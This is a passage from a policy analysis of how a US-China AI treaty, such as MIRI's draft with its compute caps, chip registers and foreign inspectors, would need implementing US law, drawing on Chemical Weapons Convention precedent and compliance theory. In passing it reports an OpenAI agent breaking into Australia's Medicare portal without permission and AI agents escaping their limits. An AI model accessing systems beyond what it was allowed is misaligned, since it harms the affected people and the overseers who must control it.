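Britain cannot make Anthropic hand over a model that the US government wants to keep in the country, but it could sign a treaty in which the US government promised to make Anthropic hand it over. That promise would bind the United States but not Anthropic. To bind the company, the US government would need an *implementing law*, a domestic statute or rule that turns the treaty obligation into a duty for people and firms. If Anthropic broke that law and the US government did nothing, the United States would be responsible to Britain for failing to keep its promise.

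Some treaties take effect in American courts without a statute, but one that creates crimes needs an act of Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not use a memorandum to turn a treaty obligation that required a statute into domestic law. The Vienna Convention bars a state from citing its own law to justify breaking a treaty, so if the Senate approved an AI treaty and Congress never passed the implementing law, the United States would be in breach even though its developers were acting lawfully.

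### How a chemical weapons treaty reaches a private factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest working precedent because it covers private companies whose products are mostly harmless. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A government that promises not to allow chemical weapons therefore has to monitor ordinary factories.

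According to the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII requires each member country to pass laws that prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention bans. Each country must also report these laws and set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW.

Many countries have set up a National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is the easy part, without passing all the laws needed to enforce it. OPCW (2024) counted 192 countries with a National Authority, 99% of the members, but only 140 with a full legal basis for regulations. An earlier edition of the report found that 148 had full penalties for chemical weapons offences. If an AI treaty had a similar record, developers in dozens of countries could break its rules without committing a crime, though few of those countries would have enough chips to attract a developer.

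The United States was slow too. Congress passed its implementing act in October 1998, eighteen months after the convention took effect, and international inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until 2000. A plant that makes or uses listed chemicals above certain quantities now has to declare them to the government, which passes the information to the OPCW. The organisation then chooses plants to inspect. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, an inspection works as follows:

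1. The US government notifies the plant, names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the site.
2. It asks the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show that the plant is one that must report and that the OPCW followed the convention's rules in choosing it, but it doesn't have to suspect the owner of anything.
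4. A *challenge inspection*, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires more. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant and probable cause.
5. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

Congress included the warrants because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. An AI treaty would face the same limit.

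The act also protects the companies. For plants that make the most common industrial chemicals, it caps routine inspections at 20 a year across the country. Inspectors may not see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it, and no sample may go to a laboratory abroad. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The convention does not let governments refuse challenge inspections on that ground, so Congress held back part of what the United States had promised. Nobody has tested this power, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

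If Congress copied these terms into an AI law, inspectors might get little of what they need to see. An AI company's research data shows what a training run is for, and a president is most likely to protect the data centres that other countries most want to see.

### The poisoned doorknob

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for her, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. The Court held that the act did not cover a purely local assault, because Congress had not clearly shown that it wanted to take over work that state police and courts normally do.

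In *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court left open the bigger question of whether a treaty can let Congress legislate on matters that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states. The court had suggested that it might in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which said that if a treaty is valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carries it out. Chief Justice John Roberts avoided ruling on this by narrowly interpreting the act under which Bond was convicted, The New York Times reported. Three other justices would have held that the treaty power could not support the conviction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

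This dispute should matter little to frontier developers. Congress can regulate interstate commerce with or without a treaty, and a company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in every state is plainly engaged in interstate commerce. The government had given up the commerce argument in Bond's case, but *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* argues that Congress can rely on it for other treaty laws. *Bond* is more useful as a warning about drafting. If Congress wants an AI law to cover a university laboratory or a hobbyist with a rack of chips, it should say so explicitly in the law.

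### What a strict draft would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI much smarter than people could kill everyone. Its governance team has written a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is useful here because its obligations are precise enough to compare with existing law. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto its decisions. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

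The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach it within a working day:

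10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

DeepSeek's V3 would have been illegal under the draft treaty, because training it took about three times the limit of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level of current models. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that originally required 81 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and lets officials lower the thresholds.

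Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. It would have to list the chips, update the list every 90 days, and get approval before moving any of them. Inspectors, cameras and power sensors would monitor what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

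Under the MIRI draft, a country with credible evidence that someone was using a data centre to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb it. A government that failed to control one company could therefore come under attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent provision. Its members can recommend collective measures and take a serious case to the UN Security Council.

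### Five obligations compared

Four of the obligations in the table come from the draft. The table also includes a general duty to guard model weights, which the draft lacks, because a cap on training achieves less if thieves can copy existing models. Italics show which section explains each power.

| Obligation | Could the US government impose it today? | Authority | What is missing | China | European Union |
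|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Yes | Defense Production Act surveys (*Finding out what a developer is building*) | A new order, and a decision to share the answers abroad | Yes, by instruction | Yes, for models meant for the EU market |
| Register chips | Mostly | The same surveys, and export rules for chips abroad (*Restricting chips, data centres and investment*) | Coverage of small clusters, and a power to move chips | Yes, though smuggled chips would be hard to count | No |
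| Cap training | Probably not | At most, the untested allocations power (*Compelling a company to work for the state, or taking it over*) | A statute | Yes, in practice | No, but it can keep a model off the market |
| Secure model weights | Partly | Export controls (*Taking a released model off the market*) | A security standard for domestic developers | Probably | Yes, for the largest models on the EU market |
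| Admit foreign inspectors | Not if the owner refuses | None | A statute with a warrant or licence | Yes, if the leadership agrees | Not under the AI Act |

### Reporting runs and registering chips

A president could revive Biden's reporting rules under the Defense Production Act with the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 operations, but lowering the threshold would weaken the rules' legal basis. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about a week, according to Scher and colleagues, and a judge might doubt that national defence depends on knowing about every project of that size.

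Sharing the reports would be harder than collecting them. The act forbids officials to disclose information a company gave in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. A president who had signed the treaty could make that finding. But the draft treaty requires a developer to show international staff all its training code and data, with safeguards against copying, and American companies would argue that this would harm national defence more than secrecy would.

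China's published rules don't require such reports, but officials could tell developers to send them, and it's hard to imagine DeepSeek refusing. The EU already requires notice of large training runs for models meant for its market, though a developer doesn't need approval before starting one.

For chips, Biden's order is again the closest American precedent. Its threshold for clusters was the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the draft's limit. A new order could set a lower threshold, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips even without one. They say clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

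A survey also wouldn't let the government move anyone's chips. Congress would have to pass a law to allow that. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment, but that clause only sets a condition on taking property and doesn't give the president the power to take it.

A Chinese register would have a different weakness, because owners of smuggled chips would be reluctant to list serial numbers that American officials could use to trace the smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In the EU, data centres that draw at least 500 kilowatts already report their energy use, but they don't have to list their chips. A site could hold roughly 400 H200s before it had to report anything.

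### Can anyone stop a domestic training run?

No federal statute clearly lets officials stop an American company from training a model in its own data centre. Even the June export order left Anthropic free to keep training Fable and Mythos. Commerce could try to use the deemed-export rules to take foreign engineers off a project. That would hurt a laboratory that relies on them, but the American staff could continue. Neither the president's emergency economic powers nor Texas's power to cut electricity is suited to stopping a purely domestic training run that officials consider dangerous.

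A president might use the allocations power in the Defense Production Act to order large data centres to do no training above 10^24 operations. There is a precedent for ordering companies to stop work. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered non-essential to close, so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. It acted under wartime allocation powers worded much like those in the later act. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation.

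But the board closed the mines because it needed their workers and machinery elsewhere. A president who stopped a training run out of fear of the model would not be allocating the chips to anything. Courts would probably rule that Congress had not clearly granted such a power, especially if the order applied to the whole industry and had no end date. The president would have a better case for taking over a cluster's capacity for defence work, which would stop the run as a side effect. A developer with enough other chips could still train elsewhere, so even a successful order would not amount to a cap.

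A compute cap therefore needs a new statute, which Congress could pass without a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposed a cap, as the MIRI text does. California's proposed emergency shutdowns could stop a single dangerous run but would not set a general limit.

Chinese law has no published cap either, but the leadership could impose one by instructing the few companies that can train at this scale, and they couldn't expect a court to intervene. The European Commission could only keep the finished model off the EU market.

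### Guarding the weights

The Commerce Department could write another export rule on model weights to replace the one the Trump administration removed. Such a rule would restrict where a company may send its weights, but it wouldn't set a security standard for weights kept in California, so a developer with poor security could comply until its weights were stolen.

Other American laws leave much of the gap open. Facility clearances protect only classified information, so they don't cover commercial models. Criminal law punishes people who steal trade secrets, but it doesn't punish owners for leaving them exposed. Officials could survey developers about how they guard their model weights, as the Biden administration did, but could not force them to improve.

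The EU is ahead of the US government here because its AI Act already includes a security duty. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect their networks to graded standards. That requirement presumably covers the computers where weights are stored, but the law has no specific rule for the weights.

A treaty would also have to deal with developers that publish their weights deliberately. Nobody can recall those copies, so the MIRI draft limits only how much further training people may give the models.

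### Foreign inspectors in an American data centre

No current American law lets the government force a private data centre to admit foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which provides for international inspections, covers chemical plants. The Defense Production Act lets the president inspect a company's premises and records when necessary to administer the act, but it doesn't mention bringing foreign inspectors. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by taking journalists into a home while carrying out a warrant, because the journalists were not there to help them do so. A data centre gets less protection than a home, but its owner could still object that a Chinese inspector was there for China's purposes.

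Nuclear power is a better model. American law requires operators of civilian nuclear plants to hold a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make them admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A developer needs no licence to run a data centre, so officials have no licence to attach such a condition to. Scher and colleagues cite the commission's own inspectors, two of whom work permanently at each commercial nuclear plant, as a precedent for constant monitoring. Those inspectors are American officials, however, so they are not a precedent for monitoring by foreign inspectors.

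Copying the chemical weapons act would not be enough either, because its warrants cover a visit with a fixed beginning and end, while the draft treaty would keep inspectors at the largest sites all the time. Congress would probably have to require a licence for large clusters and make inspectors' access a condition of it.

US law currently hinders inspections by foreign officials more than it helps them. A developer could voluntarily invite foreign inspectors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside evaluators, but it might still need the US government's permission. Showing the inspectors controlled technology could count as a deemed export, and the Commerce Department is unlikely to treat an application involving a Chinese official as routine.

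China already admits inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to its chemical plants. Its leaders could order DeepSeek to let inspectors into a data centre, so the obstacle would be their own fear of spying. The draft treaty tries to reduce that fear by allowing less physical access at sensitive sites, but inspectors could then check less. The European Commission can appoint experts to test a model remotely, but the AI Act gives inspectors from other countries no right to enter a data centre in Europe.

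### A treaty limited to disclosure or incidents

Scher and colleagues describe a much milder version as an intermediate stage. The United States and China would exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. They would also warn each other of major training runs. The reports would leave out weights and algorithms, and no inspector would visit.

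A president could carry out most of this with surveys under the Defense Production Act, and nobody would have to stop a training run or open a building to inspectors. The rule on confidential information would still apply, but a president could more easily justify telling China what a model can do than showing it the training code. Without inspections, each government would have to trust the other's reports or check them with satellites and spies.

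A treaty limited to incident reporting would expose a different gap in US powers. The White House's October reporting mandate carries no penalty, and the state laws define incidents narrowly. Surveys are a poor substitute because they are periodic, and an incident report may be useless after a week. Congress would need to pass a short law with a definition, a deadline and a penalty. The EU already has a reporting duty. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, though an AI agent that escaped its limits without causing damage might not count.

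A treaty that set a reporting deadline and a named contact in each country would have helped Australia after OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. The defence minister might then have known about the break-in before he met Sam Altman.

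## Whether a treaty would shift control or formalize it

President Trump could revive Biden's reporting rules for large training runs without a vote in Congress, but he has chosen not to. It is unclear whether a treaty would make a president use such powers. Some scholars think states mostly sign treaties that require what they already planned to do. Others think signing changes what states do later, because it makes backing out harder.

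### Treaties that ask for little

Most states keep most of their treaty promises, although other states rarely punish violations. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, concluded that punishment hardly matters. They thought governments usually break a promise because the text is vague or because they lack the means to carry it out.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but argue that this may only show that states choose easy ones to sign. They compare this to a school board member who has supported cutting orchestra rehearsals, hears very few mistakes at concerts and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Their term for a treaty's difficulty is *depth of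 cooperation*, meaning how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested a related idea on the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday business with foreigners. Countries that have accepted it do impose fewer restrictions. But the IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they accepted, and once von Stein allowed for this, the promise itself seemed to have little effect, because the countries that made it were mostly willing to comply already.

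The closest thing to an existing AI treaty is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under Biden. The convention leaves out national defence and lets each country decide how far to apply its terms to private companies, so a government could join without making a frontier developer do anything new.

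### Treaties that make reversal expensive

Beth Simmons (2000) had studied the same Article VIII in *International Law and State Behavior* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Governments that had accepted it were less likely to restrict payments later, even when they had economic reasons to. She argued that a public legal promise puts a government's reputation with investors at stake. Governments were also more likely to keep the promise when others in their region did.

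After von Stein's criticism, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Neither method is decisive, because matching cannot account for a government's private intentions and von Stein's model has to make assumptions about them.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains why a government might want to limit its own freedom. An agreement is "harder" the more legally binding and precise it is, and the more it leaves interpretation and enforcement to an independent body. A hard agreement is difficult to negotiate, but it makes each side's promise more believable to the other, so they can attempt things that neither would risk under an informal agreement.

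Simmons's argument applies only partly to AI. Importers notice at once when a government blocks their payments, and investors soon hear about it. A secret training run may go unnoticed outside the data centre, and it won't damage a government's reputation until somebody finds out. Concern for reputation would do more to make governments fulfil duties that outsiders can see, such as passing a law or admitting inspectors.

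Downs and Simmons do agree that a treaty should be judged against what governments would do without it. The table of obligations in the previous section shows what they *could* do. A treaty requiring the United States to collect reports on training runs would need almost no new legal power, yet it would change American policy a great deal. The objection that a treaty only formalizes existing powers is therefore weak when the government isn't using them.

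### Permanence

Federal control over AI developers has tended to be short-lived. Biden's reporting order lasted less than fifteen months, and the export controls on Fable lasted eighteen days. A treaty carried out by an act of Congress would be harder to undo, because only Congress could repeal the act.

Leaving the treaty itself would be easier. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw with 90 days' notice, and American presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested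 a nuclear bomb three years later.

If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, the law implementing it would normally remain in force, so the president would still have to enforce the domestic rules until Congress changed them. Much of the permanence therefore comes from the statute, which Congress could pass without a treaty. The treaty adds a reason not to leave, since the other side would then be free to resume training as well. Congress could also try to block a withdrawal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

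A treaty's permanence is also a drawback because AI changes so fast. A compute threshold that makes sense in 2027 may be far too high or too low by 2030. The MIRI draft treaty lets officials lower its thresholds, but developers would then depend on officials' decisions again.

### One rule for every developer

The June letter applied only to Anthropic, although Anthropic reported that eight other models could write the same exploit code. A treaty would normally set a rule for every developer above some threshold, which would make it harder to single out a company that had annoyed the White House.

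Any general statute would do the same for companies in one country. The treaty matters more across countries, because a developer that disliked American rules could not escape them by moving to another member state, though it could still move to a state that hadn't joined. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not cover Mistral in France or Sakana in Japan, so the two governments would have to persuade other countries to join or penalize those that refused, for example by withholding chips.

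National officials would also still do most of the enforcement, and they could audit one company every month and another never. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by letting an international body choose which plants to inspect. Under an AI treaty without such a body, a president would still have wide discretion to favour some companies, even though the rules applied to all of them.

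### Stopping together

No American statute or executive order can stop a Chinese developer from training in China, which is the main reason American officials give for refusing to slow down. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

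Suppose each government would prefer that both stop, but its worst outcome is to stop alone. Each then keeps going, and both end up in a race that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the usual solution is a treaty that lets each side check the other's compliance.

Downs and colleagues show why the threat of retaliation may not be enough to deter cheating. In their example, a treaty lowers the 100% tariffs that two countries charge each other. A country that cheats gains at once, and the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs for a while. If both agree to cut tariffs by 5%, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating if the agreed cut is more than about 37%.

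The reason is that governments care less about the future than the present. With the paper's interest rate of 5%, a loss next period counts for 0.95 of the same loss today, and a loss in the period after that for 0.95². Measured in units of what the treaty is worth to the cheat each period, retaliation costs:

Two periods: 0.95 + 0.95² = about 1.85

For ever: 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 19

A government gains by cheating when the immediate gain is worth more than 19 years of the treaty's benefits. If a government places that much value on the lasting military lead it expects from a secret training run, no amount of later retaliation will deter it, and retaliation may not even be possible against a rival that far ahead. An AI treaty would therefore depend more on catching cheats early than on punishing them. This supports the Chayeses' emphasis on transparency, and it is also why the MIRI draft has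 inspectors on site during training.

The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that expects to win has less reason to want both sides to stop. Former US official Chris McGuire says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A treaty would help only if the leaders of both countries came to fear the technology more than they fear losing, which depends on evidence about AI that neither government controls.

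### Limits on the governments themselves

Export controls, rated orders and chatbot filings all give a government power over companies. A treaty could bind governments too. The MIRI draft bans large training runs by anyone, including military laboratories. A cap that applied only to companies would leave armies and intelligence agencies as the only ones allowed to build the strongest models, which some people would consider worse than no cap.

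Officials would also lose discretion over companies. When Lutnick let Mythos back on the market, he kept the right to change the list of approved customers at any time. Under a treaty with fixed criteria, another government could object if he exempted a company he favoured. Control would move from developers to states, but each state would give up some of it to the others.

Weapons treaties have a mixed record of changing what states do. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, as the Chemical Weapons Convention required. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, before the convention existed, so Downs could fairly count this as another treaty that required largely what a state already planned to do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly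 expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

Governments can also exempt themselves from the rules. The EU's AI Act, like the Council of Europe's convention, does not cover military uses. An AI treaty with the same exemption would formalize a good deal of state control over companies but leave governments' own military projects uncovered. Those projects are hard to separate from commercial ones, since the same chips in the same building can serve a bank and the Pentagon on the same day.

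### Who wants a binding agreement

Several leading developers say they want to be bound. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for coordination within the industry and between countries on how fast to advance, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants developers to slow down while models are around human level so that they can check whether the models are safe. "The companies themselves are begging to be given this time," he says. The appeals are believable, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. But they require little of the companies as long as Washington refuses to bind them, and none of these companies has stopped competing.

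Some warnings from the industry are not calls for law. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly smarter machine, but he appealed to researchers to change course. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and went much further, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

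Trump's position has changed. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that before his talks with Xi in Washington in September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Then, after meeting Xi, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. He may object more to international bodies than to a deal with one other leader. If so, a narrow agreement with China is more likely than his speeches suggest, but he has said nothing close to supporting a limit on training.

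China sounds keener on a treaty than the United States. Xi has called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, and also calls the talks with Washington an "important pathway". Beijing risks little by favouring the UN while the United States is certain to refuse. It has not publicly offered to cap its developers' training or admit inspectors. Its support for open models would also be hard to reconcile with a strict treaty, because it cannot easily promise to control what people do with weights it encourages companies to publish.

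Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada, an American ally, told the Shenzhen summit that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks.

Critics fear that a treaty would lock in whoever is ahead. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would shut out open competitors. Under the cap on training in the MIRI draft, companies could keep running models they had trained before the ban, while a newcomer could not legally train anything to match them. The cap would therefore protect the incumbents' existing lead, though supporters can answer that it would also keep that lead from growing.

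The same could happen among states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and India has always refused to sign because it considers this discriminatory. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto, and other countries may see this as the same kind of arrangement.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly that keeping AI in few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They argue that societies should focus on withstanding misuse. This is a good argument against secretive control by two governments, but a weaker one against a treaty that only requires disclosure, because disclosure would let more people see what developers are doing.

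### What the US-China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Biden administration officials had already held an AI dialogue with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes the 2026 talks as the two countries' first.

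At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised a meeting by November. China did not adopt the name, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

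The channel was still unfinished around 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries were setting it up and that he expected them to share good practice on testing models before release. Leaders were due to work out the details in Shenzhen. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November or published rules for the channel.

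The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about weapons, but it appears in no written statement. Bessent announced the next day that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

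Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations but is probably just as easy to keep, since there is no sign that either army planned to let software start a major operation on its own. It is also about as soft as an agreement can be on Abbott and Snidal's scale, because it has no binding text, no definitions and nobody to interpret it. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, and a written rule might have affected that plan.

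The incident channel could achieve more, because it would address something that has already happened several times. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones are serious enough to pass on. The United States hasn't taken the first step, since the October reporting mandate has no penalty. The White House can't warn Beijing about a break-in that a developer has kept to itself or has failed to notice for weeks, as OpenAI did with the Australian health portal.

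Disputes over chips could disrupt the talks between Trump and Xi, who are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. China's Commerce Ministry said the November limits on renting computing power broke the two leaders' understandings, and warned of countermeasures. But it then extended its pause on restricting mineral exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

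### The Congress elected in November

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is a large majority, but still short of every threshold that matters for AI law:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill | 60 senators | 4 |
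| Override a veto, if everyone votes | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 and up to 31 |
| Approve a treaty, if everyone votes | 67 senators | 11 |

Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also pushed for action. He doubts that Congress could override a veto unless it first weakened the bill so much that it was of little use, or an incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in changed the politics. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes.

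Congress can take some measures without Trump changing his mind. It can attach popular ones to bills he can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and it can demand information. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours, and from January the committees will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. A subpoena could make a company disclose what it is training now, which no federal rule requires. But each subpoena would cover only one company, and the committee that received the answers would have no power to stop what the company was doing.

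The election did not remove any of the president's own tools. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), a law firm's note, says the June executive order and the other executive measures remain in force. How strongly voters asked for a change is also debatable. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from a libertarian think tank, notes that AI was hardly on any ballot. Voters passed many local measures against data centres, but 21 of them were in Ohio, and some only tightened zoning. Opponents of a local data centre don't necessarily want an international cap on training.

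The president matters more to a treaty than the balance of seats in Congress. Congress can override a veto, but it can't negotiate with China, and even after the Senate approves a treaty, the president decides whether to ratify it. Trump will be in office until January 2029. He could also use a *congressional-executive agreement*, which passes as an ordinary law, as the North American trade agreement did in 1993. It would need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, instead of the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

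The new Congress could affect Trump's bargaining position. Wiblin thinks stricter chip controls would strengthen the United States in any future treaty negotiation. China has a lot to lose. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from renting data centres abroad. But one version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Trump would then have to go back to Congress before he could offer those sales as a concession.

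The election has probably made it easier to pass any agreement Trump might reach with Xi. Most Democrats want more regulation than Trump does, and some Republicans who would resist a treaty from a Democratic president might accept one from him.
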